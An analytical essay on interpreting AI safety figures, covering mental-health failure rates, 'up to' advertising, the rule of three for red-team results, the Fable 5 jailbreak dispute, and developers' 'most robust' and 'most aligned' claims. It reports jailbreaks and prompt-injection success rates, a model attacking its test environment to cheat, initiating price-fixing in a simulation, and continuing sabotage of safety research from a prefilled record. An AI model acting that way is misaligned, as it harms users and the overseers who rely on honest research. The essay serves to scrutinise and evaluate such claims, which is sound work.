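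OpenAI kept its promise to include mental health and emotional reliance in its standard tests for new models. The first results, in the November addendum, were worse than October's. GPT-5.1 Instant, the successor to the October version, failed 11.7% of the hard mental health cases, up from 5.6%, and 5.5% of the emotional reliance cases, up from 1.4%. OpenAI called both changes a "slight regression". The increases are fairly small in percentage points (6.1 and 4.1), but in relative terms, which the October headline used, failures roughly doubled on mental health and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance. Early measurements on live traffic pointed to a slight improvement on mental health, with low statistical confidence.

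In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also reported having more than 900 million weekly users, but gave no new estimate of how many were in distress.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) discusses risks that emerge gradually. It reports that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% for suicide or self-harm and 52% for harm to others. All four figures come from internal tests of challenging cases, and OpenAI gave no starting or ending rates.

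"Improved by 50%" has at least three possible meanings. If the model previously gave the intended answer 40% of the time, a 50% relative rise takes it to 60%, a 50-point rise takes it to 90%, and halving the failures takes it to 70%. The relative rise is probably the most natural reading. Under that reading, the earlier model must have given the intended answer in at most two-thirds of these suicide and self-harm conversations, because no rate can exceed 100%.

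The GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026 is much better because it gives the underlying rates. In its forecast from rewritten ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI reported that rule-breaking answers on mental health would fall by roughly 40% compared with GPT-5.5, "from 0.03% to 0.02%". The rounded rates give a fall of 33%, but unrounded rates of 0.032% and 0.019%, for example, would give about 40%. That is about ten fewer bad answers in every 100,000. In the same passage, OpenAI reported a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and commented that the absolute rate remained low. The mental health rates are lower still, so the same comment applies to that improvement. These rates are shares of all ChatGPT answers, so they can't fill in the missing October rates, which concern only sensitive conversations.

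### "Up to" in window and broadband advertising

Advertising regulators were studying "up to" claims before AI developers published safety figures. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) released *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012), a study of an advertisement for replacement windows "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. Interviewers in shopping malls in five parts of the country showed each of 360 homeowners one of three versions at random: the advertisement with "up to", the same advertisement without those words, or the "up to" version with a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. The results cover the 344 people who could identify the product and brand.

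| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%", with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement promised 47% (no mention of "up to") | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| According to the advertisement, half or more of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| In the respondent's own opinion, all or almost all users would save about 47% | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Respondents' mean estimate of the average saving | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

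Removing "up to" made no statistically significant difference to any of these responses. Adding a box that stated the average helped only a little. It halved the share of people who believed that all or almost all users would save 47%, but it hardly changed the mean estimate, and only about a quarter of those who saw the box could recall what it said.

The study was too small to show that "up to" has no effect. With about 115 people per version, it could reliably detect only differences of around 18 points or more. The 12.7-point gap in the first row just missed significance, and people who saw "up to" were three times as likely to repeat the words. Still, nearly half of the people who saw "up to 47%" thought at least half of buyers would save that much, which is the misreading that matters for a safety figure.

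The FTC concluded that advertisers who use "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances. Earlier that year it had settled with five window sellers on stricter terms, under which "all or almost all" buyers must be likely to get the maximum saving. According to Arnold & Porter's *What is the FTC "Up To"?* (2012), the agency presented these terms as a remedy for those companies rather than a general rule.

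From 2012, British guidance let broadband companies advertise an "up to" speed that at least 10% of their customers could get. Research by the Advertising Standards Authority later found that most consumers expected a speed at or near the headline figure, which many would not get. CAP and BCAP, the committees that write the country's advertising codes, therefore recommended that from May 2018 companies advertise a speed that at least half of customers get at the busiest time of day, between 8 and 10 in the evening, and describe it as "average". The guidance is not mandatory, but a company that departs from it has to justify its method if someone complains.

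The advertised speeds soon fell. The consumer group Which? found that basic packages once sold as "up to 17Mbps" were now advertised at 10 or 11Mbps, which Computer Weekly's *Advertised broadband speeds dropping across UK* reported as "up to 41% lower". The 41% was itself a best-case figure because it applied only to the cheapest deals. The average drop across all deals was 15%, according to ISPreview (2018). Virgin Media's advertised speeds rose.

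CAP and BCAP also considered a range of speeds, from the 20th percentile of customers to the 80th. They rejected it partly because people overestimate where in a range they will fall. Readers can easily make the same mistake with OpenAI's "65-80%", where the median of the three topics is 65%.

A median over conversations would be useless for safety, though, because the typical conversation contains no failure with either version of the model. Another part of the British guidance fits better. CAP advises that if a significant share of customers get speeds too slow for normal use, the advertisement must include a statement such as "X% of our customers receive speeds below YMbit/s". The equivalent for ChatGPT would be the share of answers that are still inadequate when users show signs of suicidal intent, reported separately from other topics.

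## Judging a claim that testers found nothing

For some safety claims, the developer gives no percentage to convert and reports only that testers tried to break a safeguard and failed. Either the safeguard is strong or the testing was weak, and the claim alone does not show which.

Anthropic made several claims of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted the model over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it until 1 July. They disagreed about how serious it was, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

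### The rule of three

The formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse. Since *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, a clean run becomes less likely as *p* rises. A tester can therefore set an upper bound at the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*.

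If no attack succeeds in 30 trials, the true success rate could still be about 10%, and if none succeeds in 300, it could still be about 1%. These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and 300 rewordings of one attack are closer to one trial than to 300. The trials also have to resemble what real attackers do. If testers use only published techniques, and the developer has already trained its safeguard against those, finding no successes is poor evidence about how the safeguard would handle new ones.

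Hours of testing can't be counted as trials, because an hour may contain a hundred careless prompts or a small part of one careful attack. If testers found jailbreaks at a constant rate, a version of the rule of three would still work. Finding none in 1,000 hours would be consistent with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours, which is about a week's work for eight people. But the rate changes as testers build on what they learn. A thousand beginners who spend an hour each will probably not find a jailbreak that takes a specialist 40 hours of continuous work, even though they spend 25 times as many hours in total.

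### What testers did before the launch

Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of its hacking ability. Classifiers in Fable 5 look for requests about cyber attacks and a few other subjects and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", but that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief first round. An unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn (one-message) requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and judged the safeguards the most robust it had tested.

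The system card has more detail on the main tests:

| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single-turn requests; later, some steps of longer attacks |
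| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five on another method | One realistic task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public techniques | No compliance with single-turn requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The "1,000 hours" in the launch post is an estimate. Anthropic based it on the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty, which it believed took "on the order of" 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. Those testers were attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, protected by the same classifier and a similar first-stage filter. Opus 4.8 is a reasonable stand-in, but the sentence in the launch post does not mention it.

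The private bounty did use Fable 5. By the rule of three, zero successes in 2,000 submissions is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.15%, or one in 667. However, the rule assumes that submissions are independent, and those from the same person are not. If 20 people had made all 2,000 submissions, it would be safer to count them as 20 trials, and up to 14% of similar people might be able to break the safeguards.

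A bounty that pays only for success gives testers a reason to give up on a difficult target, so the systems that most need testing may get less of it. Anthropic seems to have recognized this risk, because it continued the private bounty as hourly paid work to keep participants engaged.

What testers find also depends on their access. The bounty testers could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and Anthropic listed both limits in the card. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back after a block. It completed 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. This is good evidence of improvement, but it also shows that testers can find nothing in one test even when some attacks succeed in another.

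The specialists made more progress than the crowd. UK AISI needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single-turn requests on subjects such as exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, it extended the method to longer tasks. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but UK AISI could not reliably get it to complete an attack. The institute said these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models. Some of the testers who found nothing had less time. 10a Labs, for example, spent about 20 hours on one task, while the universal jailbreaks that testers found in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers took an average of 27 hours.

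Fable 5 resisted the 30 public techniques that the partner tried, but UK AISI found that it did not resist a new one that experts developed in an afternoon or so. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all techniques, the rule of three would still allow up to about 10% of the rest to work. The partner may also have missed techniques in other public or private collections. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security vendor 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same vendor counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so its figures support Anthropic's claim of progress but contradict any impression that known techniques no longer worked.

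One chart in the launch post shows Fable 5 making no progress on a set of cyber-attack tasks. According to its caption, the tests "did not involve attempts to evade safeguards". The chart therefore shows only that the classifiers recognise undisguised attack work, which is the minimum a safeguard should do. Even undisguised attacks can take time to recognise. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

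Below another chart, Anthropic says it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on complex and realistic tasks "on our production system". That wording excludes a result from Trajectory Labs, which had exploited a real flaw in the Firefox browser while testing a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. Testing on the stand-in still counted towards the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak.

### Amazon's report and the export-control order

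The first public dispute began soon after the launch, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The company said that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information.

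The second dispute had larger consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon, a cloud provider and a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next day the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

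Officials regarded the bypass as dangerous and Anthropic as slow to react. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, previously the administration's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, even a modest bypass could be serious if it gave access to abilities that no other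 public model had.

Anthropic answered the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the technique had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Officials had heard the argument before the order and rejected it, according to Fortune (2026).

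Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show what the same technique could have done with harder material. If weak models can find a flaw, testing Fable 5 on that flaw can't show whether its extra ability was available too. Supporting the officials' stronger claim, that the technique unlocked the model's full abilities, would require a demonstration of something weaker models could not do. Neither Anthropic's account nor the one outside account of the report describes such a demonstration.

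That outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that the model had done ordinary defensive work for them. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their concern about the effect on defenders should be taken seriously. But Moussouris said the colleagues who shared it had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about the bypass.

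Anthropic also objected that no developer can guarantee that a safeguard will hold. It had written at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was "likely impossible", and it now argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. UK AISI's experience supports the first point. The UK government says that every system the institute has tested remains open to some form of bypass. The second point is weaker, because a strict standard could apply only to models with unusual abilities, as the official who spoke to Axios suggested. Still, if every safeguard can fail, the existence of a jailbreak cannot be the test for withdrawing a model. Regulators would need to know how much harm the jailbreak allows and how much work it takes.

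### The return and the 99% figure

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases", and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure is a percentage of attempts that used one known technique. A classifier trained to stop that technique should do well on it, and the figure does not show how well the classifier handles other techniques. Anthropic did not say how many cases it had tried or how much they varied. Even with no failures, it would have needed about 300 independent trials to support "over 99%" with 95% confidence, and more if some attempts got through.

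The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. At launch, the safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic gave no updated figure alongside the 99%. Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs while their adversaries keep looking. In the system card for the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. That is a stricter comparison than using the July version, which flagged more harmless requests.

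Anthropic added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public therefore learned of the testers' favourable verdict from the company they had assessed, in its own words and without the number of tests or their limits. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributed the statement to Anthropic but wrote that the researchers had "described" the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong", which made the company's paraphrase look like a quotation from CAISI. If the paraphrase is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the praise covers the old safeguards, over which the Commerce Department had restricted the model.

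### What counts as universal, and how severe a jailbreak is

Throughout the dispute, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which it defined in the system card as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". The launch post narrowed the claim about outside organisations to "long-form agentic tasks", in which the model works through many steps with tools. UK AISI's early jailbreak worked on single-turn requests in several areas of cyber attack. This was progress towards a universal jailbreak under Anthropic's definition, but it might have counted as one under a definition based on the share of single-turn requests answered.

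The stricter definition is reasonable because a real cyber attack usually takes many steps, and a method that only gets answers to isolated questions may be of limited use. But a reader could easily take "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak", and several testers had found narrower jailbreaks.

In the June post, Anthropic distinguished three types of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests in the "safety margin", which Anthropic blocks as a precaution although they are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. That fits its account of Amazon's report, but is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's finding that the model sometimes took several malicious steps, unless "reported" excludes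 tests before the launch.

After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also listed what the classifiers are meant to block, which includes ransomware and exploit writing. Searches for vulnerabilities should be blocked only when they find flaws that other widely available models cannot.

The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has four parts:

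| Part | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or types of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
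| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

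Under this rule, the rating in the Amazon case would have depended on whether the technique lets Fable 5 do anything that other available models cannot. If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic says, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, even if it was easy to use. If the technique gave access to the model's full abilities, as officials said, the gain was large. The scale would not have settled the argument, but it would have given both sides a question they could test.

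Capability gain also depends on what other tools can already do, and that baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same behaviour today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower rating makes sense for a flaw that defenders have had years to repair. But the baseline can also move because a rival has released a powerful model with weak safeguards, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 would then get a lower score even though the world had become more dangerous.

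### What later tests found

On 29 July, the non-profit FAR.AI published an independent comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks or chemical weapons. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, built by recombining known techniques, against four models and estimated what it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find such a jailbreak.

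FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. The $14,000 is only a lower bound because nobody found a jailbreak for either of the first two models, and it applies only to FAR.AI's search method. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it warned that the result was not a certificate of safety.

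This is better evidence for Fable 5 than the 1,000 hours, because the testers were independent and used a stated definition. They also found many jailbreaks in other models with the same method, which shows that the method can find them. But *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports zero for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The test can therefore separate well-guarded from poorly guarded models, but it cannot show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than its predecessor. The result from Anthropic's automated attacker is more informative about that.

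Franco (2026) ran a broader automated test, with less favourable results. He tried 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The categories extend well beyond cyber attacks, so some of the successful attacks may involve subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers do not cover.

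Anthropic changed the claim for Fable 5.1. The summary of the system card says the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest of the five levels on the draft scale, so the sentence would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks rated high. It might be true even if they had found a universal jailbreak, provided the technique was secret and difficult enough to use. A reader comparing the two models would need to know the most severe jailbreak testers found for each, and how long they looked.

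## Testing claims to be the most robust or the best evaluated

A developer that calls a model its safest, or its safeguards the most robust, is making a comparison, usually without giving most of the details. To check it, a reader needs to know the measure, the systems compared, their settings, the date and who made the judgement.

It also matters who could prove the claim wrong. If the test and the model are both public, anyone can repeat the test. If the test is private, only the developer or its contractor can. If the developer names no measure at all, nobody can refute the claim, because no result would count against it. (Advertising law draws a similar line between a factual claim and a boast.)

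### Fable 5's "most robust" safeguards

The unnamed partner's verdict on Fable 5's cyber safeguards is fairly specific about the measure and the settings. The partner tested the final launch version and based its verdict on the model's 0% rate of compliance with harmful single-message requests.

The comparison with other models is much vaguer. In its launch post, Anthropic ranked Fable 5's safeguards first among those of all the models the partner had tested, but it named only two of the others, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, both its own. It did not publish their scores or say whether the partner had tested any rival's model. Since no model can do better than 0%, the significance of the ranking depends entirely on how badly the others did. The ranking would be true whether Opus 4.8 complied with 1% of the requests or 40%, but Fable 5 would be a large improvement only in the second case.

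A test made up only of harmful requests also favours the strictest system. In this one, a model that refused every question about computers would have tied for first place. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block dual-use work, which can serve attackers or defenders, and Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 to vetted users who need help with such work.

Other evidence, such as the results of Anthropic's automated attacker, suggests that Fable 5 is harder to break than earlier Claude models. There is less evidence about how it compares with rival models. FAR.AI's comparison in July found no universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

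Outsiders can't refute the partner's verdict because they don't know who the partner is or what requests it used. If they ran a similar test and got a different result, Anthropic could reasonably answer that it was a different test. The verdict also soon became outdated, because the version the partner tested was available for three days before the suspension and Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier.

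### Gemini 3's "most comprehensive" evaluations

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that it had given the model its "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" so far, Fortune (2025) reported. The comparison covers only Google's own models. Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, made a bolder claim about capability, calling Gemini 3 "the best model in the world for multimodal understanding".

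"Comprehensive" could refer to the number of tests, the range of subjects, the hours spent or the number of outside testers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google pointed to tests in the critical domains of its Frontier Safety Framework and to work by outside organisations such as Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. Google had updated the framework two months before the launch. If each update adds tests, each new flagship model will almost automatically be the most comprehensively evaluated so far.

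Only Google could refute the claim, because only it has the records to compare its testing of every model it has released. To make that comparison, it would first have to decide what to count.

Even if the claim is true by any count, it measures effort, not safety. A developer might find 200 serious failures in 5,000 tests of one model and none in 500 tests of another. The first model had the more comprehensive evaluation, despite its failures. More testing does make undiscovered problems less likely, but developers also tend to work hardest on the models that worry them most. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It did so because Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability that no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and it later concluded that Astra had.

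SiliconANGLE reported that Google also called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet. This is a claim about results, and a reader who sees it beside the claim about testing may take the amount of testing as proof of security. Google named some specific improvements, including less sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and more resistance to prompt injection. Outsiders could compare these with other models' results if Google published the rates, but it had published none for prompt injection when VentureBeat looked in spring 2026.

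When Gemini 3 launched, Google was still giving safety testers access to Deep Think, the model's enhanced reasoning mode, before offering it to subscribers, so the evaluations Google praised may not have covered that mode.

### GPT-6 Astra, "the most aligned model in the world"

OpenAI has made similar claims of varying scope about Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it called Astra "our most aligned model to date", which compares it only with OpenAI's own models. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reported that OpenAI called Astra its most intelligent and safest model. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, an announcement on OpenAI's community forum, makes the broadest claim, describing Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

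The published evidence is strongest for the narrowest claim. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%. OpenAI also ran a "honeypot" test, which gave each model a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

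All these results compare Astra with Sol, so they show that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model only if Sol was at least as well aligned as every earlier model. Sol's 56% rate of attempted cheating gives some reason to doubt that. OpenAI designed the honeypot and strengthened its alignment training after agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra's zero is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem it set out to fix, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misalignment, such as deceiving users.

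Stronger safeguards don't necessarily mean less risk. Astra is better than Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws, so each request that gets through could do more damage. OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring may stop some requests that the model does not refuse.

OpenAI would have to compare Astra with rivals to support the words "in the world", but neither of its two safety posts makes that comparison. There is also no agreed measure of alignment, so if another model beat Astra on one test, OpenAI could point to a different test. Nobody can refute the claim as it stands.

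Anthropic made a comparable claim in June that is easier to check. The summary of the Fable 5 system card says that the underlying model, Mythos 5, "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". The card later identifies the measure as Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to probe another with simulated users and tools. The non-profit Meridian Labs and UK AISI ran it. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, graded the results, which limits the effect of any judge favouring its own maker's models. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best score on nearly all of six measures, but the summary leaves out both "tied" and "nearly all".

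The Petri test was fairly small, with 173 scenarios. That is about an eighth of the roughly 1,450 in Anthropic's own audit, although the card describes it as about a quarter.

Anyone can download Petri, but only selected partners can use Mythos 5. Testers can use Fable 5 instead, but its classifiers may refuse a request or pass it to Opus 4.8, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. This happened on roughly 8% of tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its index of capability tests. Testers have to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers.

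The ranking also depends on the test. Andon Labs, whose results are in the same system card, had Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Fable 5 behaved worse than GPT-5.5 on price-fixing. It was the only model to initiate the practice, which it described in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

### The best prompt-injection score and the browser results

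Sometimes a reader can test a superlative against other results in the same document. Anthropic wrote in the card that Fable 5 was its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection, because it shares its core model with Mythos 5. It reported these success rates for attacks on models using extended thinking:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
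| Coding, no extra safeguards, per attempt | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, no extra safeguards, per attempt | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Browser, no extra safeguards, per attempt | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Browser, safeguards in use at the time, per attempt | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Browser, updated safeguards, per attempt | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

The card's summary highlights the first row as the best result yet on that benchmark. The lead over Mythos Preview is 1.3 points on a test with 19 scenarios, and all three models scored 0.1% with a single attempt.

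Mythos Preview was not generally available, so the fair comparison for Fable 5 is Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use, but in the browser, with Anthropic's safeguards at the time, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was apparently the more robust choice for customers who wanted a web-browsing agent in June. Anthropic reported this plainly and developed updated safeguards in response, but was still planning to deploy them when it published the card.

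The benchmark in the first row is also the one Anthropic uses to compare its models with other developers' models. Anthropic's models have scored at or near the best possible result on it for several releases, but the company has not found a good replacement that allows fair comparisons across developers. The harder tests, on which its models show more weaknesses, compare Claude models only with each other.

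### The summary score for misaligned behaviour

In the launch post, Anthropic summed up Mythos 5's alignment in one sentence, calling its level of misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The evidence is a composite score from an automated audit. AI investigators probed the model in about 2,900 sessions, and another model graded each session on several dozen scales. The launch post shows the average score on one of these scales, a catch-all for misaligned behaviour.

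Anthropic warns in the system card that the absolute scores depend partly on which scenarios it chose, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. "Similar to that of Opus 4.8" is therefore much more informative than "low". Choosing Opus 4.8 as the baseline also makes the result look better, because the card reports that Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview, the model it was replacing for Anthropic's partners.

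An average over the 2,900 sessions can hide a serious change in one behaviour. If a particular failure comes up in 50 sessions, and the model's score in those sessions rises from 1 to 5 on the ten-point scale, the overall average goes up by only 0.07.

Anthropic's audit found a weakness in how Mythos 5 handled "prefilled" conversations, in which investigators inserted harmful messages as though the model had already written them. Mythos 5 was more likely than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8 to continue writing harmful messages.

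Broad ratings can also change without any change in the model. In the detailed assessment in its June card, Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from its models' misaligned actions "very low". In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low rather than very low, explaining that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

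### What "seven times more likely" compares

The analysis by Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. This figure, the most alarming in the analysis, also comes from tests that used prefilling. UK AISI ran the tests, and Anthropic published the results in the card.

UK AISI had each model work as a research agent inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 made none when it started from scratch. In a separate test, UK AISI gave each model a record in which it appeared to have begun sabotaging the research, and checked whether it would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued 14% of the time, Mythos Preview 2%, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 1% each.

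"Seven times" is therefore 14% divided by 2%, with Mythos Preview as the baseline. The ratio would be 14 against either Opus model, so Simula chose the smaller figure. But its summary omits the prefilled record, so most readers would conclude that Mythos 5 sabotages research unprompted seven times as often as its predecessors. UK AISI never saw it sabotage research unprompted. Simula also describes the finding as the model working against tests of its own behaviour, which is not quite what UK AISI measured.

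The ratio of seven is also imprecise. Because of rounding alone, it could be anywhere from about 5 to 10. The card does not give the number of trials. If there were 100 independent trials per model, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6 to 30. An increase is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The increase still matters because, as UK AISI noted, a model might start misbehaving in real use, for instance after misunderstanding what a user wanted, and then persist. One misbehaving copy might also influence others by passing on a record of its actions. But models may never encounter this situation outside a test. UK AISI called the result "noteworthy" and its implications uncertain, while Anthropic wrote that it did not find the behaviour fully novel or actively dangerous.

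In the same tests, Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the other three models. Simula's summary leaves out this improvement.

### Whether Anthropic buried the bad news

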